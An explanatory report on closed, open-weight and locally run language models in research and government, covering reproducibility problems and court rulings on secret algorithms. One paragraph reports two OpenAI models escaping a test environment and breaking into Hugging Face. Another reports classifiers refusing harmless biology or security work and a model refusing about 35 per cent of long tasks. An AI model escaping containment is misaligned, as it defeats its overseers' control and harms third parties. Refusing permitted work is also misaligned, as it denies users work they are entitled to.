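# Closed AI models, open weights and local deployment in public research and government

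## What closed, open-weight and locally run models are

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developer trains it by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the program predicts its training text well. The model's computations are then determined by the weights and the architecture, which is the fixed plan of calculations that uses them. A model is closed if its developer keeps the weights secret, so that users can only send text in and get text back, and open-weight if anyone can download the weights and run them. Local deployment means running a model on hardware that the institution using it controls.

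Public bodies use both closed and open-weight models. Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 models became available for US government work in August 2026. Agencies use them through a version of ChatGPT with FedRAMP authorisation, the federal clearance for cloud services. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced a custom ChatGPT for a Pentagon platform with 3 million civilian and military users. *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026) described an offer of NVIDIA's open Nemotron models on air-gapped systems, which are cut off from unsecured networks. In the wider market, open-weight models made up more than half of the commercially available foundation models in 2025, according to *AI openness*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site.

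The choice between closed, open-weight and locally run models matters more than most software purchases do, because a researcher may need to run the same model again in two years, and a ministry may have to explain to a citizen how it handled a complaint.

### One request through a hosted closed model

Suppose a ministry wants to sort 20,000 responses to a public consultation on planning law by topic. An official writes a script that sends each response to a supplier with an instruction to pick one topic from a list. The supplier runs a trained model on the text, a step called inference, which doesn't change the model's weights. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) define a closed model as this whole arrangement, in which text goes into a hidden procedure containing one or more models and text comes out.

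The supplier may place its own text, called a system prompt, before the ministry's. Small changes in a prompt can shift a model's answers a good deal. Anthropic's *System prompts* publishes one version of the core prompt for the company's Claude apps, used in some chats with web search off, but not the other versions. Those prompts do not apply to the API, the interface through which programs send requests, so they would not affect the ministry's script. A supplier can still add hidden text to API requests. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API and got the right one, then got it again in French after adding a system prompt that asked for French. Something upstream of his prompts had supplied the date. A date is unlikely to change how a model sorts planning responses, but the ministry can write, keep constant and log only its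 own prompt, and has no way to check whether the hidden text contains anything else.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5 as a single product name for a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that picks between them for each message. OpenAI kept retraining the router on signals such as users switching models by hand, and smaller versions took over once a user hit a usage limit. An official who pasted responses into the chat window could therefore get different models on different days. The script is less exposed to this because an API caller names the model. Willison noted that the automatic routing in the later GPT-5.1 was not available through the API. Still, naming the model is only a limited guarantee of getting the same version each time. The page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the default snapshot as "gpt-6-astra", with no date.

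According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, classifiers on the company's recent models can decline a request before or during the answer, and harmless work in biology or cybersecurity sometimes triggers them. A laboratory's comments on where to site a pathogen research building might trigger them too. The ministry would get a normal reply marked as a refusal, usually with the policy area named. If it has switched on fallback, a second Claude model answers and the reply names that model. The ministry can log all this and choose its own fallback models, but it cannot see the classifier itself, and Anthropic does not publish its default routing for each model.

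Anyone who skips that log can end up with data from different models under a single name. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, covers outside groups' tests of Claude Fable 5. On one test of long tasks, evaluators reported that the model refused about 35 per cent of them and that Claude Opus 4.8 took over midway. The testing firm Artificial Analysis counted the fallback answers, so its scores blended two models. Consultation responses should trip filters far less often, but the remedy is still to record which model produced each answer. The UK AI Security Institute's *Fallbacks* shows how the institute's testing software does this.

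A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and software then picks one in a final step called sampling. Suppose a model is sorting a response by topic and gives "housing" 55 per cent, "transport" 40 and "environment" 5. If the software samples at those probabilities, it will label the same response "transport" in two runs out of five. A setting called temperature, T, changes the probabilities by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling. At T = 0.5 the three figures become about 65, 34 and 1 per cent, and as T approaches zero the software always picks "housing".

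This control is disappearing from the newest closed models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells customers to leave out temperature and two related settings. Customers can instead choose among five effort levels, which control how deeply the model reasons. They cannot switch the reasoning off, but the model determines when and how much it reasons. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic never returns the raw reasoning text, only a summary on request. Michaelov and colleagues add that even the APIs with sampling controls do not offer fully deterministic output.

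The ministry receives a topic label, along with the model's name, the reason it stopped generating text and the number of tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* list an export feature from October 2026 that lets customers trace their requests in their own monitoring tools. They also list a watermark that Anthropic adds to text from several models. An auditor could therefore reconstruct fairly well what the ministry sent and received, but the procedure in between stays with the supplier, which may also change or retire the model.

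### The same request on the ministry's own server

Under the definition that Michaelov and colleagues use, a ministry that downloads an open-weight model gets the complete weights, the tokenizer that splits text into tokens, a description of the architecture, and code that can output the full probability distribution for any input.

The steps are the same, but the ministry now controls each one as a file or setting. The only system prompt is the one the official writes or leaves in the software. There is no router unless the ministry builds one. The official can set sampling to take the most probable token every time, but has to remember to do so, because popular software for open models often samples at random by default. The ministry can log the exact weights file, the software version, the type of graphics processor and any reasoning text the model writes.

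The ministry also gets access to the model's probabilities, which most closed services withhold. It could send a human reader every response whose most likely topic has a probability below 70 per cent. With text output alone, the official would have to ask the model how confident it is, and Michaelov and colleagues point out that the number it writes has no guaranteed relation to the probability it computed. If the model keeps confusing two topics, the ministry can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a few thousand responses that staff have already sorted. Some suppliers also sell fine-tuning of closed models, but they keep the altered weights.

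People who run an open-weight model themselves also avoid the supplier's filters. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face staff first used Claude models to analyse the attack, but the guardrails blocked much of the work. They got further with a version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

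According to *Unlocking the Weights*, an August 2026 guide by the law firm Cooley, whoever runs the model becomes responsible for access controls, maintenance, monitoring, safeguards against harmful content and fixing security flaws. An agency that self-hosts may also lose the supplier's promise to cover legal claims over the output.

Then there is the hardware. The weights have to fit in memory, and a simple rule gives the size:

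memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

A model with 70 billion parameters, or weights, each stored in 16 bits (2 bytes), needs 140 billion bytes, or about 140 GB. That is more than one 80 GB graphics processor can hold, so the ministry would need at least two. Quantisation shrinks the model by storing each weight in fewer bits, with some loss of accuracy. At 8 bits the same model takes 70 GB, and at 4 bits it takes 35 GB, less than half the memory of one processor.

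The rule gives a minimum, because quantised files also store scaling factors that turn the short numbers back into usable ones. NVIDIA's NVFP4 format, which Hugging Face's copy of GLM-5.2 used, stores an 8-bit factor for every 16 weights. That makes 4.5 bits per weight, or about 39 GB for 70 billion parameters. The text being processed also takes up memory, especially when the server handles long documents or many users at once.

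### Public weights and whose machine

Whether a model's weights are public is a separate question from who runs the machine. The report has so far paired "closed" with "hosted" and "open" with "local", which often go together.

| | Outside company runs the machine | Institution runs the machine |
|---|---|---|
| **Closed** | GPT-5.6 through ChatGPT Enterprise | OpenAI's o3 on a supercomputer at Los Alamos |
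| **Open-weight** | A downloadable model on a cloud company's servers | Nemotron on an agency's isolated system |

Closed models are no longer unusual on government machines. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) put o3 on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network that it shares with the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories. Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* describes a Google product that lets customers run Gemini models inside their own networks. SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* lists Singapore's GovTech agency among the early adopters of Gemini on premises. Google Cloud says a separate air-gapped version runs on a Google platform authorised for US Secret and Top Secret work.

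The customer still does not get the weights. Gemini runs in what Google Cloud calls confidential virtual machines, which keep their contents unreadable to whoever operates the hardware, and a remote check confirms that nobody has tampered with them. Dave Driggers, whose company Cirrascale sells such a machine, says in VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) that the model is held only in volatile memory and is erased when the power goes off. A new version arrives over a brief private connection or on a replacement server. The customer benefits from a model that does not change between updates but cannot inspect it. It is also unclear who runs the hardware. One Google page describes it as the customer's own, while Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* calls it "Google-managed".

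The opposite case is running an open-weight model on somebody else's machine, which is cheap and easy to start with. *AI openness* distinguishes developers, who train models, from providers, who host them, and names firms such as Deep Infra that only host other developers' models. Researchers can also use the National Deep Inference Fabric, a US facility that gives free access to the internal states of widely used open-weight models, without having to buy a server.

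Michaelov and colleagues seem slightly too generous in saying that renting an open-weight model solves the problem of unstable versions. Anyone can download the same public file later, but a renter has to trust the host about which file is running and at what precision. Their paper lists quantisation, hardware and software versions among the things that change a model's behaviour.

People who want local AI to protect sensitive data therefore need something different from people who want open weights to examine the model. A sealed Gemini server meets only the first need. The research facility meets the second but would be useless for a ministry's confidential files.

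### Two kinds of black box

Critics often call hosted models black boxes, a phrase that covers two complaints. The first is that the supplier keeps the system prompt, routing rules and filters secret. The second is that nobody, including the supplier's own engineers, can simply read a large neural network's billions of weights to find out why it gave a particular answer.

Local deployment of an open-weight model removes much of the secrecy, but not all of it, because the weights do not include a list of the training documents and many developers never release one. The second difficulty, working out what the weights represent, also remains. The ministry can inspect all 70 billion numbers on its server, but none is labelled with a topic such as "housing". The weights let it measure which parts of the network respond to which words, which is impossible without them. Yet Michaelov and colleagues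 rate closed models "no" and open-weight models only "sometimes" for research into internal mechanisms. Asking the model for its reasons does not settle much either, because the reply is also generated text and may misdescribe what the model did.

### The positions

Michaelov and colleagues argue that researchers should use an open-weight model if at all possible, and that reviewers should be free to reject papers that don't justify relying on a closed one. Others make a similar case for government, where an authority may owe people an explanation of its decisions, or may not want a supplier to be able to read its files or end its service.

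Defenders of hosted closed models argue that these models are more capable and better maintained. Brookings favors open weights but acknowledges that control over deployment gives closed suppliers a strong incentive to keep investing in their products. Others think open weights are not enough and want the training data and code as well. Some worry about releasing weights at all, because a developer cannot take them back once they are published. *AI openness* suggests judging that danger by how much a release adds to the risks that closed systems and search engines already pose.

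Much of this depends on facts that people can check: whether a local model gives the same answer twice, how far open-weight models trail closed ones on the work agencies do, whether access to weights helps anyone hold an agency to account, and whether an agency can run downloaded weights safely.

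## The case from research: findings must be repeatable

When researchers use a language model to sort text, the model is their measuring instrument. Reproducibility, which means getting the same result again from the same data, model and procedure, therefore depends on the model not changing.

Suppose the ministry wants to know how many of its 20,000 consultation responses oppose a policy, and the true figure is 30 per cent. Two numbers describe how well a model does this job. Sensitivity is the share of opposing responses that the model labels as opposing. Specificity is the share of all other responses that it correctly labels as not opposing. The ministry will then see

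measured share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose a ministry uses a model to count the opponents of a proposal in 20,000 consultation responses, of which 30 per cent are opposed. With a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent, the model labels 30.5 per cent of responses as opposed (27 per cent correctly and 3.5 per cent wrongly), so the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. The supplier then updates the model, and sensitivity falls to 80 per cent. If the ministry repeats the consultation and gets the same mix of views, the model labels 27.5 per cent as opposed (24 plus 3.5). The count falls from 6,100 to 5,500 only because the model changed.

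Collecting more responses would not help. With 20,000 responses in each round, the drop is more than six standard errors, so an analyst would confidently report a fall in opposition. A model with 80 per cent sensitivity in both rounds would have understated opposition each time but got the trend right. Someone who tracks opinion over time may therefore reasonably prefer a somewhat worse model that does not change.

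### Three problems with closed models

Michaelov and colleagues made the fullest version of this argument in March 2026. They write about research whose conclusions about a model's behaviour are meant to hold the next time someone runs the model. They see three obstacles, which they call the versioning, credit assignment and information restriction problems.

Versioning is the problem in the consultation example. Any conclusion about a model assumes that its name will still refer to the same model next month. When Michaelov and colleagues wrote, OpenAI had three dated versions of GPT-4o, and the plain name could point to a different one after each release. A supplier could fix most of this by letting users pick an exact version, keeping old versions running for a reasonable time and giving some assurance that it was doing both. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no supplier that did all of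 this. The usual advice to authors is to record the version and date, but that mainly helps later readers know when not to expect the same behaviour.

Credit assignment means working out which part of a product produced a result. If a closed model gets better at arithmetic, the language model may have improved, or the supplier may have attached a calculator. Hidden prompts, filters and routers create the same uncertainty. Michaelov and colleagues see no reliable way for an outsider to resolve it, although a supplier could choose to host the bare model, as OpenAI did with the original GPT-3. A researcher who wants to explain why one model beats another needs to know which part was responsible. The ministry can mostly ignore the problem, because it doesn't matter to the ministry whether a router or a model picked the label, as long as the whole arrangement stays the same.

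The information restriction problem arises when researchers can see only the text a model produces. To find out whether a model has learned a rule of grammar, a researcher can compare the probability it gives a correct sentence with the probability it gives the same sentence with one error. Without probabilities, the researcher has to ask the model which sentence is correct, a different test that earlier work suggests favours larger models with more training in answering questions. Michaelov and colleagues also give the example of a camper who has forgotten her pillow and stuffs an old sweater instead. The researcher wants to know whether the model gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water" as the stuffing. If a closed model answers only "clothes", the researcher can't tell which of the two it rates as more likely.

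Their table of research goals follows from these problems:

| Research goal | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a task | Yes | Yes |
| Produce a candidate solution that people can check | Yes | Yes |
| Measure how a model behaves | In principle, if the versioning problem is dealt with | Yes |
| Compare models | In principle, if versioning and credit assignment are dealt with | Yes |
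| Explain a model from its behaviour | In principle, if all three problems are dealt with | Yes |
| Explain a model from its internal workings | No | Sometimes; may also need training data or code |

The first two rows cover a lot of useful science. One success shows that a task is possible, even if the model later becomes unavailable. A mathematician can check a proof from a closed model, because the proof's correctness doesn't depend on how the model found it. Michaelov and colleagues also accept closed models in studies of how AI affects people, because those are the products people use. For example, a study of bias in a popular chatbot has to test that chatbot.

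They are less convincing on what to do when only a closed model seems good enough. They argue that reported performance alone is generally not a proper reason to choose one, because outsiders cannot rule out the problems above. That is fair for scores in a supplier's announcement. But a researcher may have tested both kinds of model on her own hand-labelled data and found that the closed one makes half as many errors. She has good evidence for her choice today, and the problem arises only when somebody tries to repeat her work.

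### How the argument developed

Language researchers were making part of this case soon after GPT-4 appeared. Anna Rogers, whose proposal Willison (2023) quoted in *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*, argued that nobody should have to compare their work with a model that is not open and reasonably reproducible. According to ChemistryViews' *Open-Source AI Models for Scientific Advancement*, Arthur Spirling argued more broadly that companies could change their training data or their business at any time, so researchers should work together on open models such as BLOOM, which Hugging Face built with more than 1,000 volunteers.

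*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), published in July 2023, compared how the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered the same questions, including whether a number is prime. Confino (2023), in *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple...*, reported the result that made headlines, a fall from 98 per cent correct to 2 per cent on the prime number task.

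Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), both at Princeton, pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would get full marks. They tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", while GPT-3.5 had switched the other way. They argued that the models' behaviour had changed, but that nothing showed they had lost an ability. Companies train the underlying model once, at great expense, and then often adjust its behaviour through cheaper fine-tuning.

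The revised paper by Chen and colleagues tested the models on 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent. Guessing would score about 50 per cent on such a list, and the June version of GPT-4 called 98.7 per cent of the numbers composite. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four.

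The two teams tested the March version on different composites, which probably explains why it scored 84 per cent in one test and seemed to be only guessing in the other. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even and easy to spot. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30.

Their objection is a good point about ability, but it does little to help anyone who needs repeatable results. A researcher who sent March's prompt in June got different answers, regardless of what the model could have done with a better prompt. Narayanan and Kapoor made this point themselves, adding that OpenAI kept its dated versions for only a few months. The experiment is also limited because Chen and colleagues compared two versions that OpenAI offered side by side under different dates. They showed what happens when a user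 moves from one version to the next, but not whether a dated version changes while people are using it.

The argument then appeared in other journals. *The dangers of using proprietary LLMs for research* (Ollion, Shen and colleagues, 2024) weighed the merits and limits of proprietary models for social science. *Using proprietary language models in academic research requires explicit justification* (Palmer, Smith and Spirling, 2024) stopped short of calling for a ban and would let researchers use a closed model if they gave a good reason. *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility* (McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues, 2026) brought the case to psychology and called for standard reporting and a preference for open models. Michaelov and colleagues added a table for judging the justification by what the study is trying to find out.

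### What happens when others repeat the studies

*Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering Studies* (Angermeir, Amougou et al., 2025) reports an attempt to reproduce published results that relied on commercial models. The team started with 85 papers from two leading software engineering conferences in 2024. Of these, 69 used OpenAI models, and 18 of the 69 came with code and data that looked complete. Only five of the 18 were complete enough to run. The team ran experiments from each of the five up to 30 times, with a limit of $500 per study. They partly reproduced two of the five studies and fully reproduced none.

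The largest gap between reported and reproduced results was in a study of translating computer programs from one language to another. The study reported a success rate of 79.9 per cent for programs written in Python, but the replication team never got above 56 per cent in 15 runs. The study did not give the exact version of GPT-4, so it is impossible to say how much of the gap comes from the model. A study of software that reads system logs was reproduced much more closely, with 25 of 32 results falling inside the range the team observed.

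Most of the problems had little to do with closed models. Among the 18 papers, missing files affected six, trouble with the versions of other software six, faulty code five and retired models five. Angermeir and colleagues call retirement the only obstacle specific to commercial models. Most of the others would also have prevented the replication of a study that used open weights. Ten of the 18 papers had not fixed the exact model version in their code, which left too few using dated versions for the team to test OpenAI's promise that these stay stable.

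Authors cannot prevent a model's retirement by being careful, as they can with the other failures. One of the five studies used a model called code-davinci-002 for most of its experiments, including the tests of what each part of its method contributed. OpenAI has since withdrawn that model. The team could rerun only a side comparison on GPT-3.5, in which the new method did worse than its baseline in two of three programming languages.

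Michaelov and colleagues write that research on a retired model expires with it, and they note that both versions of GPT-3.5 in the prime-number study are gone. "Expires" is a little strong, because if the researchers saved the model's answers, anyone can still redo the statistics or compare the labels with the original texts. But nobody can run the checks that matter most for a paper that recommends a method to others: trying the model on new texts, rewording the prompt to see whether the result holds, and investigating why the model made a particular mistake.

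If a study is repeated with a newer model, a different result could come from the change of model alone. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, a paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, gives an idea of how large this effect can be. Economists often ask a language model to score how exposed each occupation is to AI, then use the scores to study jobs. The paper applied the most common scoring rules to identical tasks with three frontier models. The average score differed by a factor of 3.6 between models, and agreement was as low as 57 per cent. In one analysis of US counties, the estimated effect changed from negative and significant to positive and insignificant depending on which model produced the scores.

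Even with open weights, those economists would not have known which model was right. Others can repeat a downloaded model's scores, including the mistakes, but a researcher still has to show that the scores measure what they are supposed to measure.

A second review covers many more papers in less depth. Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, checked 640 papers from 2020 to 2025, along with any files their authors had shared, for warning signs. They found access or licensing problems in 35.9 per cent of the papers, missing or incomplete code in 35.5 per cent and missing version details in 32.2 per cent. Only 13.3 per cent had no warning signs. Access and licensing problems affected 28.7 per cent of papers in 2023, 49.6 per cent in 2024 and 40.2 per cent in 2025.

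Siddiq and colleagues plausibly link the rise to commercial models, but their figures can't really prove it. They count a missing licence file as an access problem and an unspecified software library as a versioning problem, whatever kind of model a paper used. The recent papers also come mostly from three top conferences, while the earlier ones come from a much wider mix.

### Adding an open model as a baseline

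Siddiq and colleagues recommend that any study of a closed model include at least one open model for comparison. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025), written by 22 researchers and last revised in June 2026, makes the same recommendation. The teams behind the reproduction study and the guidelines overlap, so this support is not quite independent.

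The guidelines recommend an open baseline but do not require one. The recommendation applies when the language model is central to the study and the researcher controls which model to use. Researchers can leave the baseline out and explain why if they are observing programmers work with a commercial tool, or if participants cannot reasonably do every task twice. Baltes and colleagues concede that open models often trail the best closed ones, need expensive hardware and take skill to set up. They tell reviewers to judge whether the baseline serves the study's purpose and not to mark authors down because the open model scored worse.

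Adding a comparison with an open model would be a real change in practice, since half of the 85 papers that Angermeir and colleagues examined had none. If the open and closed models support the same conclusion, a reader has some reason to think that the conclusion will still hold once the closed model is no longer available. If they disagree, the reader can repeat only the open model's part of the work and must take the closed model's result on trust.

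Researchers who use an open model also need to get the same model each time they run it. In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie classified sentences from British manifestos through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different hosting companies. They found that following the standard advice, to use open weights and set the temperature to zero, was not enough to make such results reproducible. Baltes and colleagues list OpenRouter among the ways to reach an open model, so a researcher could follow that part of the guidelines and still have this problem.

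In *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance*, Hung (2026) tested four open-weight models on their knowledge of different countries. Hung chose open-weight models because published weights do not change and others can repeat the work, but all 35,880 answers came from hosted copies, which left some doubt about which model was answering. A few early requests to one model went to a different host from the rest, and another model answered under the name "mistral-large-latest", which could later point to a newer model. Hung reported these details, so another researcher can at least look for the right files. Running those files locally removes the doubt, though small numerical differences between machines can still change some answers.

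### How far dated versions, saved outputs and human labels help

Defenders of closed models can reply that a study needs correct labels more than a permanent model. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Arti-“fickle” Intelligence*, urge political and social scientists to stay focused on inference, meaning what a study can properly conclude about people, and use the validation of model output as their main example. If a closed model's labels match those of careful human readers, the model is adequate for the study, and a later researcher can check a different model the same way.

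A dated version prevents the false drop in the consultation as long as the supplier keeps that version running and unchanged. That may be enough for the ministry if its two rounds are a few months apart, but it isn't enough for a survey that runs for ten years.

Saved outputs preserve a record of what the ministry did. An outsider could count the 6,100 opposing labels again and read a few hundred of the responses behind them. But the ministry may not be allowed to publish responses that contain names and addresses, and old outputs don't show how the model would label new responses.

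Human labels are the most useful of the three, because they can reveal a change even when the supplier has not announced it. Suppose staff label a random 500 responses, of which about 150 will oppose the policy. Running the updated model on those 150 should give a sensitivity of about 80 per cent, give or take six points, which is enough to show that it has fallen from 90. The ministry can then correct its total:

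true share = (measured share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the new figures this is 0.225 ÷ 0.75, or 30 per cent, which is correct. With the old sensitivity it would be 0.225 ÷ 0.85, or 26.5 per cent, which is further from the correct figure than the uncorrected 27.5 per cent. The ministry therefore has to run the labelled sample through the model again after every update, but staff don't have to relabel it.

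The corrected figure is also imprecise. A sample of 500 gives only rough estimates of the two error rates, which leaves a margin of about three points either way, as large as the false drop the ministry was trying to remove. Cutting the margin to one point would take several thousand human labels, which would require staff to read a good part of the consultation themselves.

Because people make mistakes too, Baltes and colleagues suggest that two or three experts label responses independently, discuss their disagreements and write down rules until they agree reliably. Their usual target is 0.8 on Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. They warn against using agreement between several language models as a substitute, because the models may share a bias.

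The ministry would still not know when to check for a change. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) proposed that researchers send models the same wide range of questions every day or every week and keep the answers, to detect unannounced changes. It acknowledged that this would be costly and complex across many models, topics and languages. A single ministry could do a much smaller check by running its 500 labelled responses through the model before each new batch.

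## The case from public law: decisions must be explained and open to challenge

When a public body uses a model to assess someone's benefit claim or visa application, an error affects that person directly, whereas the errors in the consultation example distort a total. The person can't go to a different government, and usually has a legal right to know why the decision went against them. Critics of closed models in government argue that a supplier's secrecy can prevent people from exercising that right.

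### What public bodies owe

A public body has only the powers that the law gives it, and courts can check how it uses them. It therefore has several duties to account for its decisions, whereas a shop can usually turn a customer away without saying why. The details of these duties differ between countries.

The most familiar public law duty is to give reasons that are specific enough to be useful. In Texas, for example, federal case law requires a school district that dismisses a teacher to state the cause in enough detail for the teacher to show any error. If the district based the dismissal on a score from a secret method, its officials may not know how the method produced that score.

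An appeal depends on the reasons given for a decision, because nobody can rebut a calculation they haven't seen. It also depends on records of the information the official had. If the official used a hosted model, those records leave out any hidden instructions from the supplier.

Public bodies are also supposed to treat like cases alike. A supplier's update can break this rule if it changes the model between two applications with the same facts. Random sampling can also break it, whether the model is hosted or local.

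Freedom-of-information laws let people ask for official documents, but they often protect business secrets. Texas's law, for example, exempts trade secrets obtained from others, according to the state's Attorney General. A request can also fail because the agency doesn't have the document, and an agency that uses a hosted closed model never has the model's weights.

Courts have mostly dealt with these problems in older kinds of software. The three best-known rulings concern a criminal risk score, a statistical rating of teachers and a credit assessment. None of these systems was a large language model, so the courts' reasoning applies only partly to such models.

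### Loomis and the secret risk score

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also driven the car in a shooting, which he denied. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a tool made by the company Northpointe. COMPAS compares a person with a group of similar people and rates three risks of reoffending from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three. The judge mentioned the scores when ruling out probation and gave him six years in prison followed by five of supervision.

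Northpointe treated its method as a trade secret and did not disclose how it weighed the factors. Loomis argued that he therefore couldn't check whether the court had sentenced him on accurate information. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that he had seen the same report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his record, such as his 12 previous arrests. In the court's view, he could have corrected any wrong answer or argued that other facts made the score misleading.

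The justices also restricted how judges may use COMPAS. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or treat it as the deciding factor in whether the person can safely stay in the community. The judge must give other reasons that support the sentence on their own. Reports with COMPAS scores must carry written warnings, including that the maker has kept the tool's weighting secret and that nobody has validated the tool on people in Wisconsin.

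The argument about the 21 answers is weaker than it looks, because a defendant who can check them can find a wrong arrest count but not a badly chosen weight or a programming mistake. The two sides disagreed in court about how the tool used gender, and even the state could not settle the question. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS works and had received few answers. The court had refused a brief from Northpointe that might have helped. Freeman (2016) argued in *Algorithmic Injustice* that the court had failed to protect Loomis's right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure.

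It is also unclear how much secrecy improved accuracy. Abrahamson cited a study in which a model using only four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of previous arrests) performed as well as COMPAS.

The ruling is weak support for secret tools, because the score made little difference to the case. The sentencing judge said he would have passed the same sentence without it. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack added that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. According to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, which left the ruling in place without endorsing it.

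The Wisconsin court's reasoning is harder to apply to a language model. Loomis had a list of answers to check, but if a model reads a 60-page case file and describes someone as high-risk, any sentence in the file could have affected the result. However, disclosure would help that person less than it would have helped Loomis, because Northpointe could have told him how much each previous arrest counted, while a language model's supplier has no such number to disclose.

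### Houston's teachers and the right to a second test

Houston's school district used EVAAS, a system made by the software company SAS, to rate teachers from 2011 to 2015. EVAAS compared the growth in test scores of each teacher's students with the state average. SAS then divided the result by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, to get an index that sorted teachers into five ratings. A teacher with an index of −1.99 was rated "below" and one with −2.01 "well below", although one expert in the case said the difference was not meaningful.

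The district aimed to keep no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective, and between 20 and 25 per cent of those teachers left in each of three school years. SAS kept its code secret from both the district and the teachers. The district did not check the scores and admitted that teachers could not reproduce their own. It refused records requests on the grounds that the information was a trade secret and that the district did not have it.

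In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas let the teachers' main claim go ahead. Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. By the time they appealed, their urine samples no longer existed. The appeals court had held that the controllers had a right to test the samples themselves, and Smith held that teachers had a similar right to test their scores.

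The district replied that the Constitution did not allow teachers to put SAS out of business by making it reveal its secrets. Smith agreed, but held that the district could not use those secrets to justify violating its employees' rights. The proper remedy was to strike down the policy and leave the secrets undisclosed. This reasoning puts the burden on public bodies that use closed models today. A supplier may keep its method secret, but an agency may then be unable to use that method for some decisions.

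Smith decided only that the claim was strong enough to go to trial, and the parties settled first. According to AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, a statement from the national teachers' union, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not independently test or challenge. The teachers lost their other claims. Smith accepted that a government may use a blunt measure of performance, even one with serious flaws, if it has some rational connection to a legitimate goal.

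Of the three rulings, this one carries over best to language models. A teacher would have needed the test results of students across Texas to recalculate one EVAAS score. The union's expert couldn't reproduce the scores even with much more access to the code than a teacher would get. But to rerun a language model on one claimant's file, an expert needs only the file, the prompt, the settings and the same model. An agency that archives an open-weight model can provide all of these. An agency that used a hosted model the supplier has since retired can't provide the model, much as the laboratory couldn't provide the urine samples.

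Smith distinguished whether SAS had calculated a score correctly from whether the score measured good teaching. As with the economists' exposure scores, rerunning a language model can settle only whether the result was calculated correctly, not whether it measures what it is meant to measure.

### A credit check in Vienna

The European case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month. An automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked for an explanation, the firm sent her a score that implied very good credit and said it had given certain personal data equal weight. It claimed that trade secrecy protected it from having to say more.

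An Austrian court ruled that this was not enough, and the customer then tried to enforce the ruling through Vienna's city authorities. An expert appointed by a Vienna court recommended giving her the mathematical formula and the values assigned to her. The expert also wanted her to see a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could check the firm's account.

In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles people to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must let them understand which data the system used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is sufficient, because neither is concise and intelligible. Telling someone how far different data would have changed the result might be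 enough.

A firm that claims a trade secret must give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also ruled out national laws that always put trade secrets first. The law firm CMS summed up the practical advice as "Don't disclose the algorithm, explain it" in *CJEU landmark ruling on the right of access and automated decision-making* (2025).

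This right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so a public body can avoid it by having an official make the decision, but not by simply adding a signature at the end. In its SCHUFA ruling of 2023, the CJEU held that producing a credit score can count as an automated decision if another party relies heavily on it. The Vienna ruling left the practical result open. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), notes that the national court has to decide the dispute.

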